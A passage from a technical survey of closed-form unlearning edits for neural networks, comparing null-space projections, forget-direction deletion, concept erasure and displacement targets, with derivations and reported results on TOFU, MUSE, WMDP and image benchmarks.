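Retained keys normally have at least small components in every direction, so in practice every eigenvalue of the retain Gram matrix is positive and the closed form gives an edit of zero. Fang and colleagues therefore keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.01. Wang and colleagues likewise choose a threshold $\gamma$ and build $N$ from the eigenvectors with $\lambda_i < \gamma$. This $N$ projects onto the near-null space, where retained keys have only small components.

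The "constraint" now permits some change in retained outputs. Splitting the change by eigenvector gives

$$\|\Delta W K_r\|^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\|\Delta W u_i\|^2.$$

A projected edit has $\Delta W u_i = 0$ wherever $\lambda_i \ge \gamma$. Every other term has $\lambda_i < \gamma$, so the sum is at most $\gamma\sum_i\|\Delta W u_i\|^2 = \gamma\|\Delta W\|^2$, which gives UUE's bound:

$$\|\Delta W K_r\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta W\|.$$

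The right-hand side grows with the edit, so it is no longer true that an editor can make the edit as strong as necessary at no cost. How strong it must be depends on the forget keys. For a forget key $k$ with target $d$, a projected edit gives $\Delta W k = \Delta W N k$, so hitting the target requires

$$\|\Delta W\| \ge \frac{\|d\|}{\|Nk\|}.$$

If only a hundredth of the key's length lies in the near-null space, the edit may have to be a hundred times larger than if all of it did. The ridge term penalizes such large edits, so forgetting is incomplete.

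UUE's bound is still stricter than the one for GROM's weighted penalty because it limits the total shift over retained tokens, not just the average. No single token in the retain sample can therefore shift by more than $\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|\Delta W\|$.

The effect of an absolute threshold also depends on the number of tokens, because each eigenvalue is a sum over them. For example, the retained keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 0.1)$ have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, so a threshold of 0.02 allows edits along the second direction. Repeating each key ten times adds no information but raises the eigenvalues to 10 and 0.1, and the same threshold then excludes both directions. In a Gram matrix summed over 100,000 keys, a threshold of 0.01 allows only directions along which the keys' average squared component is below $10^{-7}$. Rescaling the hidden states also changes the eigenvalues, so a $\gamma$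 tuned for one layer or model may not suit another.

An engineer can avoid this by dividing the Gram matrix by the number of tokens, as Batorski and colleagues do in their penalty, or by fixing the fraction of directions to leave free, as in *Nullify*. However, dividing makes a single rare token less influential as the sample grows. Without dividing, one retained token with a component of at least $\sqrt{\gamma}$ along an eigenvector is enough to exclude that direction from the edit.

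### How a projection differs from a penalty

The same split by eigenvector makes it possible to compare the two approaches directly. In GROM's objective, the retain term and the ridge together equal

$$\sum_i\left(\frac{w_r}{r}\lambda_i + \mu\right)\|\Delta W u_i\|^2,$$

so each direction has a price that rises in proportion to its eigenvalue. A projection has only two prices:

| Eigenvalue of the direction | Price under the penalty | Price under the projection |
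|---|---|---|
| zero | $\mu$ | $\mu$ |
| positive, below $\gamma$ | $\mu + w_r\lambda_i/r$ | $\mu$ |
| $\gamma$ or above | $\mu + w_r\lambda_i/r$ | infinite |

For a single forget key, the size of the edit along each direction is proportional to the key's component there divided by that direction's penalty weight. Under the penalty, the edit therefore uses every direction in which the forget key has a component, but makes less use of the more heavily penalized ones. The penalty also has a soft threshold at $\lambda_i = \mu r/w_r$, where retained data double the weight that the ridge alone would set.

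The projection treats all directions on the same side of its cutoff alike. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the edit can use a direction with eigenvalue 0.009 as freely as one that no retained key uses, but it can't use a direction with eigenvalue 0.011, even if most of the forget key lies there. A penalty suits forget data that occupy moderately used directions, where a hard cutoff would leave nothing to edit. A projection suits edits that need large displacements and can make them in directions the retained keys barely use, because the edit stays out of heavily used directions whatever target is chosen.

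As the retain weight $w_r$ grows, the penalty solution approaches the exact null-space solution. GROM's bound on the average retained shift is proportional to $1/w_r$, so the limit satisfies $\Delta W K_r = 0$. The best null-space edit never changes a retained output, so its objective value is the same at every $w_r$, and the penalty solution's value is never higher. The limit therefore satisfies the constraint with an objective value no higher than that of the best null-space edit. Because the best null-space edit is unique, the limit must equal it.

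The two-dimensional example from the previous section, with retained key $(1, 0)$, forget key $(0.6, 0.8)$, target $-1$ and $\mu = 0.1$, illustrates this limit. Its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0, and

$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The edit has the form $(0, t)$ and minimises $(0.8t + 1)^2 + 0.1t^2$, so

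$$t = -\frac{0.8}{0.64 + 0.1} \approx -1.081.$$

The forget output moves by $0.8t \approx -0.865$ and the retained output by exactly 0. The penalty with $w_r = 10$ gave similar shifts of $-0.866$ and $-0.008$. If the forget key were $(1, 0)$, the same as the retained key, its projection would be zero and the output would not move. For these identical keys, the penalty with $w_r = 1$ shifted both outputs by $-0.476$.

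In a real model, only a zero edit satisfies the exact constraint, so increasing the retain weight eventually shrinks the edit to zero, as in GROM's results on TOFU. A projection with a threshold is therefore a separate choice about which small changes to retained outputs to accept, not the limit of the penalty as the retain weight grows.

### What UUE's ablations test

Wang and colleagues varied only the threshold, using Phi-1.5B on TOFU's forget01 task. The table also includes scores for the original model and for the reference model, which was fine-tuned without the forgotten authors.

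| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE-L, forget | ROUGE-L, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 0.521 | 0.953 | 0.929 |
| UUE, $\gamma = 0.001$ | 0.042 | 0.521 | 0.332 | 0.923 |
| UUE, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.054 | 0.520 | 0.318 | 0.923 |
| UUE, $\gamma = 0.1$ | 0.054 | 0.504 | 0.315 | 0.908 |
| Reference | 1.000 | 0.499 | 0.438 | 0.932 |

The trends match the bound. A smaller threshold frees fewer directions for the edit and slightly weakens forgetting, while a larger one lets the edit use directions that retained data use more, which lowers both utility and retained ROUGE-L by about 0.015. But changing the threshold a hundredfold moved every score by less than 0.02. Most of the edit's effect must therefore come from directions with eigenvalues below 0.001, and few directions that matter to the forget set can lie between 0.001 and 0.1. The threshold seems easy to choose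 on this task, though the test had only 40 questions about two invented authors.

Wang and colleagues also removed the projector by setting $N$ to the identity. Utility and retained ROUGE-L fell substantially, and forget quality fell too. UUE's objective has no retain penalty, so without the projector the formula doesn't use the retain data, and only the ridge limits the damage. Similarly, GROM's utility dropped to zero when its retain weight was zero. The ablation shows that an edit needs some protection for retained outputs, but it does not test whether a projection protects them better than a penalty would.

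Wang and colleagues also varied the ridge strength on forget05 with the projector in place. A stronger ridge generally raised utility and ROUGE-L on retained data but weakened forgetting, while a weak ridge reduced utility. If the constraint were exact and covered everything worth keeping, the strength of the edit would not affect retained answers. They attribute the damage to knowledge that the retain sample does not cover, which no threshold can protect. The near-null directions also allow some change in the sampled outputs, in proportion to the size of the edit.

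### Projection without the closed form

Several methods keep the projector but find the edit by gradient descent. Lin and colleagues do so in ZeroUnlearn-GD, which they designed for removing many facts at once. (For a few dozen facts they use a different closed form, whose projector comes from the forget data.) They want the new outputs on forget keys to match a neutral target $M_n$, such as the output for an end-of-text token, and also to be perpendicular to the original outputs $M_f = WK_f$. The edit minimises

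$$\|M_f^\top(W + \Delta W)K_f\|^2 + \|(W + \Delta W)K_f - M_n\|^2 + \|\Delta W\|^2$$

subject to $\Delta W = \Delta W N$, where $N$ comes from their sample of general knowledge. Setting the projected derivative to zero gives

$$Q\,\Delta W\,H + \Delta W = Z,$$

with

$$Q = M_fM_f^\top + I, \qquad H = NK_fK_f^\top N, \qquad Z = M_nK_f^\top N - QWK_fK_f^\top N.$$

In AlphaEdit and UUE, known matrices multiply $\Delta W$ only on the right, so one inverse isolates it. The perpendicularity term also multiplies $\Delta W$ by $Q$ on the left, which makes this a Sylvester equation. Lin and colleagues show that it can be solved in principle by stacking the entries of $\Delta W$ into one long vector. The resulting linear system has a matrix with one row and one column for every entry. For the down-projection of Llama-3-8B, that matrix would be 59 million by 59 million, or about 3.4 quadrillion numbers.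 They estimate that this method takes $O(d^6)$ time and $O(d^4)$ memory for a matrix of width $d$, so they use gradient descent instead, which reaches the same optimum because the objective is convex.

The equation does have a much cheaper exact solution, however. Both $Q$ and $H$ are symmetric, so we can write $Q = P\Theta P^\top$ and $H = R\Phi R^\top$, where $P$ and $R$ hold eigenvectors and the diagonal matrices $\Theta$ and $\Phi$ hold eigenvalues $\theta_i$ and $\phi_j$. In these coordinates the equation separates into one scalar equation per entry:

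$$(P^\top\Delta W R)_{ij} = \frac{(P^\top Z R)_{ij}}{\theta_i\phi_j + 1}.$$

This requires two eigendecompositions, and the larger is the same size as the one that produced $N$. The method therefore uses gradient descent only for convenience and could have stayed in closed form.

Lin and colleagues removed 1,000 facts from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and compared ZeroUnlearn-GD with AlphaEdit and MEMIT. On the fact set MCF they found:

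| Method | Efficacy (lower is better) | Generalization (lower is better) | Specificity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| ZeroUnlearn-GD | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 |

The methods that forgot more also lost more neighbouring facts. ZeroUnlearn-GD lost 40% of the unedited model's specificity, even though its projector is meant to remove the conflict between forgetting and preservation. General fluency hardly suffered, with perplexity on ordinary text (lower is better) rising only from 12.9 to 13.1. The projector may well protect what the model uses for general text but not the near neighbours of a forgotten fact. On ZsRE the order was the same, but forgetting was much weaker. ZeroUnlearn-GD reduced efficacy from 33.8 to 25.3 and specificity from 29.6 to 25.3.

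Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *KUDA* that a strict projection obstructs removal because forget and retain data share many directions, so they relax the projector's threshold until enough directions are free. They apply the projector to each gradient during training instead of to a finished edit. The final weight change obeys the same constraint if every step does, and the loss can be any function of the model's hidden states. They report near-complete removal with a utility loss of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP.

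Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, build the projector into LoRA, a common training method in which the weight change is a product $BA$ of two thin matrices. Their method, NSRU, trains

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{q}\,B A N,$$

where $\alpha/q$ is LoRA's usual scaling factor and $q$ the rank. Training teaches the model a written refusal for each forget question, lowers the probability of the original answer, and includes an ordinary loss on retained answers. They apply it to the attention matrices of the last 16 layers, including some whose outputs feed a nonlinearity. A closed form could not aim at a target there, but the projector still works, because an output that does not change before the nonlinearity does not change after it.

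Whereas AlphaEdit and UUE confine the edit to directions that retained data barely use, NSRU blocks only the few directions that the data use most. Ju and colleagues take one hidden state per retained example (on TOFU, at the last token of the prompt) and find at most 128 leading directions. They protect the smallest set of these that accounts for 90% of the squared length along all of them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose attention inputs have 4,096 dimensions, this leaves at least 3,968 directions free for the edit.

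Such a loose projector cannot preserve much by itself, as their ablation on forget05 confirms:

| Variant | ROUGE-L, retain | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.980 | 0.626 |
| NSRU | 0.963 | 0.686 |
| Without the projector | 0.902 | 0.612 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.297 | 0.000 |

Removing the projector lowered utility by 0.07, while removing the retain loss made the model useless, so the retain loss accounts for most of the preservation here. On WMDP, the full method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 63.6% to 27.3%, which is close to chance, and lowered its MMLU accuracy only from 57.7% to 56.5%.

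In *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran a control that UUE's ablation lacks. They want a model that answers questions about images to stop recognizing a person's picture but keep the written facts about that person. They train only the visual part of the model, again with LoRA. At each layer they divide the retain Gram matrix by the number of tokens, take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues as the rows of $A$, freeze $A$ and train only $B$. The number of free directions equals the rank of the LoRA update, so there is no threshold to set. But fixing the number risks including directions that retained data depend on.

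To find out whether the choice of directions matters, or only the fact that there are few of them, they compared this edit with one confined to equally many random directions. The table gives accuracy on image questions from MLLMU-Bench, for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Variant | Forget | Retain | Real-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.8 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 32.2 | 43.2 | 45.6 |
| Random directions | 32.4 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
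| Near-null directions | 29.6 | 45.0 | 47.0 |

Restricting the edit to random directions worked about as well as ordinary LoRA, while restricting it to near-null directions improved both forgetting and retention. The gains are only one to three points, but they come from the choice of directions, since the two restricted edits have the same number of trainable parameters. All three edits also used losses on retained images, so the gains were measured with a penalty already in place, as in NSRU.

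Every later forgetting request reuses the same frozen $A$ and starts from the $B$ left by the previous request. When the researchers split the forget set into five successive requests, accuracy on retained images still fell from one request to the next, though more slowly than with the two comparison methods.

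## Projecting out directions found in the forget data

The projector $N$ in the previous section came from the retained data and determined which directions an edit could use. An editor can also build a projector from the forget data and use it to delete components along the directions found there. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) points out that singular value decomposition identifies a subspace to protect when applied to retain samples and directions to suppress when applied to forget samples.

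The simplest edit of this kind needs no displacement target. If the columns of $F$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the forget keys, replacing $W$ with $W(I - FF^\top)$ makes the layer's output zero for every forget key. The edit also removes $FF^\top k$, the component along the forget directions, from each retained key $k$. Nothing in the formula limits the size of that component, so retained outputs need separate protection. If a forget key is a weighted sum of retained keys, an exact null-space edit leaves its output unchanged, whereas projecting out the forget directions sets that output to zero and changes retained outputs too.

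### Deep Unlearning

In *Deep Unlearning*, Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023) made image classifiers forget a whole class this way. They ran a few hundred images from each set through the network and collected the keys at every linear and convolutional layer. For convolutional layers, they flattened each image patch that the filter covers into a column, which turns the convolution into a matrix multiplication.

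They then decompose $K_f$ and $K_r$ separately. A singular value decomposition of $K_f$ gives perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U_f$, and a singular value $\sigma_i$ for each. These vectors are the eigenvectors of $K_fK_f^\top$, and the $\sigma_i^2$ are its eigenvalues. Let $s_i = \sigma_i^2/\sum_j\sigma_j^2$ be the share of the keys' total squared length that lies along vector $i$. Each vector gets a weight

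$$\lambda_i = \frac{\alpha s_i}{(\alpha - 1)s_i + 1},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. At $\alpha = 1$ the weight equals the share, and as $\alpha$ grows every weight rises towards 1. The weight is one half when $s_i = 1/(\alpha+1)$, so $\alpha$ acts as a soft threshold. With $\Lambda_f$ as the diagonal matrix of weights, the scaled forget space is $P_f = U_f\Lambda_fU_f^\top$. The scaled retain space $P_r$ has the same form, with its own $\alpha$. Without the weights, both matrices would be the identity, because $U_f$ and $U_r$ each contain a full set of directions.

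The last step subtracts what the two spaces share and projects the weights:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W\left(I - (I - P_r)P_f\right).$$

$P_f$ extracts the forget part of a key, and $I - P_r$ removes the components that this part shares with the retained data. The layer then subtracts the remainder from the key.

Subtracting the shared part reduces the damage to retained keys but does not rule it out, as the two-dimensional example from earlier sections shows. The retained key is $(1, 0)$ and the forget key is $(0.6, 0.8)$. With one key per set, every weight is 1 or irrelevant, so $\alpha$ has no effect. After the edit, the layer handles the forget key as if it were $(0.6, 0)$, which is its component along the retained direction. The retained key also changes. Its component along the forget key is $(0.36, 0.48)$, and the edit subtracts the part of that component outside the retained direction,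 $(0, 0.48)$, which leaves $(1, -0.48)$. With exact projectors, retained keys are unchanged only if each forget direction either lies in the span of the retained keys or is orthogonal to all of them.

To balance retaining and forgetting, Kodge and colleagues search a grid of values for the two scaling factors. They compute new weights for each pair, measure accuracy on some training images, and keep the pair with the highest value of retained accuracy × (1 − forget accuracy). *Unmerge* (2026) notes that this choice depends only on training accuracy. For the cat class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the best values were 100 for the retain space and 3 for the forget space. With these values, a retained direction gets half weight when it accounts for about 1% of the squared length, while a forget direction must account for 25%. The chosen edit therefore protected many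 retained directions and fully targeted only the dominant forget ones.

The main experiments removed one class at a time. The table gives averages over ten choices of class, with accuracy in percent.

| Classifier and data | Retained classes, before | Retained classes, after | Forgotten class, before | Forgotten class, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 94.9 | 0.03 |
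| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 76.6 | 73.6 | 74.3 | 0.3 |
| VGG11, ImageNet | 68.6 | 66.4 | 72.6 | 0.6 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 80.0 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 0.2 |

The transformer result attracted attention because ImageNet has a thousand classes and the edit used only about 1,500 training images. A competing one-step method reached 79.9% accuracy on the retained classes with 9,990 retained images, but only 55.0% with the 999 that Deep Unlearning used. On CIFAR-100, where Kodge and colleagues were able to retrain, the retrained ResNet18 scored 76.8% on the retained classes, about three points higher than the edited network. The edited networks also made plausible mistakes. After one network was edited to forget cats, it most often labelled cat images as dogs, the class it had most often confused with cats before the edit.

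Forgetting a whole class is a favourable case. Kodge and colleagues state that their algorithm assumes a clear difference between forget and retain data, and that forgetting a random subset of the training data would require further changes to the method. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) supports this by showing that the image features of the forget and retain sets separate naturally when the forget set is a class, but much less when it is a random sample across classes, because both sets then come from nearly the same distribution. Many language-model tasks resemble the random-sample case. In TOFU, for instance, both sets contain the same kinds of questions about similar invented authors.

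Even a distinctive behaviour may not lie along a few directions. *InstantForget* (2026) tested projection on image classifiers with backdoors, where a hidden pattern in the image triggers a label an attacker chose. It projected singular-vector directions out of the features, trying 54 settings for each of four trigger types. At the best setting, one type of trigger still worked 14% of the time, and the other three worked between 68% and 94% of the time. *InstantForget* concludes that projection is useful for diagnosis but unsafe as an unlearning method.

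### ZeroUnlearn

Lin and colleagues brought deletion to language models with ZeroUnlearn (ICML 2026), which they designed for forgetting a few dozen facts. It deletes directions from the layer's outputs, rather than from the keys as Deep Unlearning does. It multiplies $W$ on the left by a square matrix $T$ instead of adding a matrix to $W$, so a key $k$ that used to give the output $Wk$ now gives $TWk$.

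As before, $M_f$ holds the old forget outputs and $M_n$ the neutral ones. With $M_r = WK_r$ for the retained outputs, Lin and colleagues start from

$$\|M_f^\top TWK_f\|^2 + \|TWK_f - M_n\|^2 + \|TWK_r - M_r\|^2.$$

The orthogonality and neutral-target terms are the same as in ZeroUnlearn-GD, and the third term penalizes changes to retained outputs.

They then make the orthogonality exact. Let the columns of $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the old forget outputs, and let $P = I - VV^\top$ be the projector that deletes those directions. Since $M_f^\top P = 0$, any matrix of the form $T = P\tilde T$ makes the first term zero. They add a penalty on the size of the change and minimise

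$$\|P\tilde TWK_f - M_n\|^2 + \|P\tilde TWK_r - M_r\|^2 + \|\tilde TW - W\|^2.$$

The closed form is

$$T = P\left(M_nK_f^\top + M_rK_r^\top + W\right)W^\top\left(W(K_fK_f^\top + K_rK_r^\top + I)W^\top\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the effective matrix $P\tilde T$ after projection, not the minimiser $\tilde T$, as Lin and colleagues present it. The minimiser also contains the term $I - P$, because the size penalty is smallest when the directions that $P$ removes are left unchanged. Multiplying by $P$ removes that term, so the edited weights are the same either way.

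The formula is easier to interpret after some rearranging. Substituting $M_r = WK_r$ and using $PM_f = 0$ gives

$$T = P + P M_n M_f^\top G^{-1}, \qquad G = M_fM_f^\top + M_rM_r^\top + WW^\top.$$

The first part deletes the old forget directions from every output. The second adds back some of the neutral state, in proportion to how much an output resembles the forget outputs. It has the same structure as MEMIT's formula, with outputs in place of keys and $WW^\top$ as the ridge term.

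For a single forget fact with old output $m$ and neutral output $m_n$, the new output is $c\,Pm_n$, where $c = m^\top G^{-1}m$ is always below 1. If retained outputs are strong in the direction of $m$, then $c$ is small and the new output is close to zero, so the neutral state has little influence. An ablation in Llama-3.2-3B is consistent with this. Removing the neutral target, which reduces the formula to $T = P$, raised efficacy on the ZsRE facts only from 27.9 to 30.0 (lower is better), a smaller difference than the spread between random samples of facts.

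### The lower bound on retained error

Lin and colleagues write that this construction lets them "elegantly avoid the trade-off between catastrophic forgetting and model capacity". They argue that with $n$ forget facts and one key for each, $P$ deletes at most $n$ directions. Llama-3.2-3B has 3,072 output dimensions, so forgetting 50 facts leaves more than 98% of those dimensions available.

But $T$ acts on every output of the layer, including the retained ones. After the edit, no token can produce an output with any component along the old forget outputs. For any choice of $\tilde T$, we can split the error on retained outputs into the part that $P$ keeps and the part that it deletes:

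$$\|P\tilde TM_r - M_r\|^2 = \|P(\tilde TM_r - M_r)\|^2 + \|(I-P)M_r\|^2 \;\ge\; \|(I-P)M_r\|^2.$$

The two parts are perpendicular, so there is no cross term and the retained error is at least $\|(I-P)M_r\|$, the total component of retained outputs along the deleted directions. This quantity does not depend on $\tilde T$, so a better neutral target or a heavier retain weight cannot reduce it. The exact orthogonality constraint therefore gives forgetting priority over retention where the two conflict.

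The bound is small when there are few forget facts and their outputs overlap little with retained ones. If retained outputs were spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, deleting the directions for 10 facts would remove about 0.3% of their squared length and shift each output by about 6% of its length. The shift would be 13% for 50 facts and 57% for 1,000. These figures are optimistic because outputs from the same layer are seldom spread evenly. If a retained output has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a forget output, forgetting that fact shifts the retained output by half its length.

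Projection does more damage when all outputs share a component. Suppose the layer adds roughly the same vector to every token. The average of 50 forget outputs then estimates that vector well, since the differences between facts largely cancel. This average lies in the span of the forget outputs, so $P$ deletes it, and every other token also loses most of the shared vector. Counting the deleted dimensions doesn't reveal this loss, because one direction out of thousands can carry much of the signal.

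Lin and colleagues tested different forget-set sizes, and their results are consistent with the bound. On the fact set MCF, specificity fell from 20.6 with 10 facts to 14.9 with 50 and 12.2 with 1,000, while perplexity on ordinary text rose from 13.1 to 14.3.

Left multiplication also loses the freedom in key space that null-space edits rely on. Keys have more coordinates than outputs, so two clearly different keys may have similar outputs. $T$ acts only on the outputs, so it cannot treat such keys differently. In the two-dimensional example, the layer has a single output coordinate, so any nonzero forget output spans the output space. $P$ is then zero and the edited layer outputs zero for every input, whereas the null-space edit could change the forget output without changing the retained one.

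### Double Projections

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) combines deletion with a constraint from retained data. The method edits image generators and uses text embeddings of concepts such as "church" as keys, as in the closed-form editor by Gandikota and colleagues. When a preserved concept resembles the erased one, that editor's squared penalty allows the preserved concept's output to shift too. Zhang and colleagues prove a lower bound on this shift relative to the shift in the erased concept.

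Their method first replaces the concept with a safe proxy. The engineer picks one or more harmless concepts and puts their embeddings in the columns of a matrix $S$. The proxy for a forget key $k$ is its projection onto their span,

$$k^* = S(S^\top S)^+S^\top k,$$

where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which still works if some columns are redundant. This keeps the part of the concept that safe concepts can express and drops the rest.

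The second projection finds an edit that makes $k$ produce the proxy's output $Wk^*$, subject to $\Delta WK_r = 0$ for the preserved concepts. With $N$ as the projector onto the left null space of $K_r$, the smallest such edit is

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(k^* - k)(Nk)^\top}{\|Nk\|^2}.$$

This is the null-space edit of the previous section for a single forget key, with no ridge and the displacement target $W(k^* - k)$. It exists whenever $Nk$ is not zero, which means the erased concept is not in the span of the preserved ones.

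With a fixed target, a short $Nk$ would again require a very large edit, and the proxy can prevent this. Suppose the safe concepts span the same space as the preserved ones. Then $k^* = k - Nk$, so the target shrinks along with $Nk$, and the formula becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W(I - uu^\top), \qquad u = \frac{Nk}{\|Nk\|}.$$

The edit deletes one direction, the part of the forget key orthogonal to every preserved key, and is never larger than $W$. In the two-dimensional example, the layer would treat the forget key as $(0.6, 0)$, as with Deep Unlearning, but would leave the retained key at $(1, 0)$. Zhang and colleagues point out that a richer safe subspace usually means a smaller update.

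In their main experiments, however, they used a single hand-picked concept as the safe subspace, such as "temple" for "church". They erased ten kinds of object one at a time and measured how often an image classifier recognized each one in the generated pictures. The table gives averages over the ten objects, in percent or percentage points, for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the newer generator FLUX.

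| Generator | Edit | Accuracy on the erased object | Accuracy lost on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | None | 85.9 | – |
| Stable Diffusion | Penalty (Gandikota and colleagues) | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | Double Projections | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| FLUX | None | 90.6 | – |
| FLUX | Penalty (Gandikota and colleagues) | 23.9 | 2.2 |
| FLUX | Double Projections | 1.0 | 0.6 |

The two edits used the same replacement concepts and took about seven seconds each on Stable Diffusion, so the comparison nearly isolates the constraint's effect. One implementation difference favours Double Projections, because the older editor's code changes only the last word of a phrase. For "golf ball", it replaced "ball" and left "golf" unchanged. Without "golf ball" and "cassette player", the two objects this affected most on Stable Diffusion, the erased accuracies are nearly equal, at 1.3% and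 0.8%. The gap on other objects remains, with losses of 5.0 and 1.9 points, so the constraint seems to improve preservation more than forgetting.

Preservation was still imperfect, even though the formula allows no change on preserved keys. Zhang and colleagues explain that the keys in a real prompt differ from those in the matrix. The text encoder adds a vector for each word's position, and its attention layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so "church" as the fifth word of a sentence has a slightly different key from the one the engineer recorded. On FLUX, they edited the embedding layer, which comes before these steps, and the loss on other objects was smaller. The two generators also differ in other ways, so the choice of layer may not account for the whole improvement.

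### Comparison with LEACE

*LEACE* (2023) also removes directions in closed form, but it aims to hide a label and to move the hidden states as little as possible. It proves that no linear classifier can predict a label from hidden states better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same mean state. For two classes whose means differ by $\delta$, with overall mean $\bar h$ and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the smallest change that achieves this is

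$$h \;\mapsto\; h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h - \bar h)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Every state moves along $\delta$ by an amount that accounts for how hidden states normally vary. An orthogonal projection would ignore that variation and move the states further on average. Because the formula acts on $h - \bar h$, it leaves any component that all states share unchanged, unlike ZeroUnlearn's projector. If the two classes were forget and retain data, LEACE would stop a linear classifier from telling them apart, but it would not delete everything the forget states contain. It also does not preserve any particular retained state, because it minimises only the average movement. Even a small average movement can damage the model's predictions. When *LEACE* erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA-7B, the model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per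 byte, while erasing equally many random directions left it at 0.69.

This change is linear apart from a constant, so an engineer could fold it into the next weight matrix and its bias. Applying a projection only while the model runs, without changing any weights, is weaker. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), which removes classes from image and audio classifiers, notes that the network still encodes the forgotten class internally after such a projection, so it adds fine-tuning that trains the features to avoid the forget directions.

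Erasing a label also becomes harder when it is correlated with something worth keeping. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study hospitals that share hidden states of chest X-rays for diagnosing a collapsed lung but want to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, a common treatment. They prove that when the diagnosis and the tube are correlated, no eraser can hide the tube from linear classifiers both across all patients and among patients with the same diagnosis without destroying the linear signal for the diagnosis. In their tests, LEACE weakened the diagnostic signal, and classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. They therefore equalize the mean states of patients with and without a tube separately within each diagnosis. This recovered most of the lost diagnostic performance and left about as much information about the tube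 as LEACE did, but fitting the eraser requires labels for both the tube and the diagnosis.

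## Choosing the replacement output, the matrix and the layers

The closed forms work for any displacement target, so after deciding how to protect retained outputs, an editor must still choose what the layer should output on forget tokens, which weight matrix to change, and in which layers. The first choice determines what "forgetting" means, since edits that make the model avoid one word, stop writing, refuse or write nonsense can all satisfy the same equation.

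### Five displacement targets

On TOFU and MUSE, Batorski and colleagues lower the score of the word that the model has memorized. A language model scores each word $g$ by multiplying its final hidden state with a vector $w_g$, the word's row in the final matrix. This score is the word's *logit*, and a higher logit makes the word more likely. For a forget token whose next word is $g$, the target is

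$$d = -\beta\,\alpha_g\,\frac{w_g}{\|w_g\|},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and $\alpha_g$ is a weight between 0 and 1. If nothing came between the edited layer and the final matrix, the logit of any word $v$ would change by $-\beta\alpha_g\,w_g^\top w_v/\|w_g\|$. The memorized word would lose $\beta\alpha_g\|w_g\|$, and words with similar vectors would lose something too. Later blocks and a final normalization do come in between, so this is only approximate.

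The target does not specify a replacement, so the model outputs the next most likely word. It can also push the probability of the correct answer below that of a model that never saw the answer. On TOFU's forget10 task, the average probability of the correct answer fell to 0.00 after rounding, compared with 0.12 for the reference model.

The *specificity weight* $\alpha_g$ spares words that retained text also needs. If $f_f(g)$ and $f_r(g)$ are the word's shares of all tokens in the forget and retain text,

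$$\alpha_g = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{f_r(g)}{f_f(g)}\right).$$

A word that never occurs in retained text gets a weight of 1, a word twice as common in forget text as in retained text gets 0.5, and a word at least as common in retained text gets 0. As a side effect, the objective penalizes any shift at a token with zero weight, just as it does for retained tokens. If a forgotten author's father was a doctor, and "doctor" is equally common in the retained biographies, the edit protects the model's knowledge of that fact.

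To test the weight, Batorski and colleagues set it to 1 for every word. Their Final Score fell from 0.790 to 0.727 on forget05 and from 0.747 to 0.727 on forget10. On MUSE, where the score runs from 0 to 100, it fell from 76.2 to 72.4 for Books and from 55.5 to 42.1 for News. The unedited model scores 40.5 on News, so nearly all of the benefit there disappeared. They conclude that the weight is what preserves utility. However, setting every weight to 1 also makes the whole edit stronger, and they kept the values of $\beta$ and $w_r$ tuned with the weight in place. A weaker edit without the weight might have recovered part of the loss.

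Suppressing words does little on WMDP, where the answer is the letter of a multiple-choice option. For that test Batorski and colleagues use

$$d = c\,u,$$

with the same random unit vector $u$ for every forget token and $c = 45$. The idea comes from RMU, a gradient-based method that, as *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes it, pushes hidden states toward a scaled random vector. In RMU that vector is the destination, whereas GROM adds it to whatever the layer produced before. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 73% to 29%, close to chance. Because the test is multiple choice, it gives no indication of what the edited model writes in reply to an open question about biology.

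ZeroUnlearn has a destination. Lin and colleagues want the layer to respond to a forget key $k$ with the output $m_n$ that belongs to an end-of-text token, so that the model stops instead of answering:

$$d = m_n - Wk.$$

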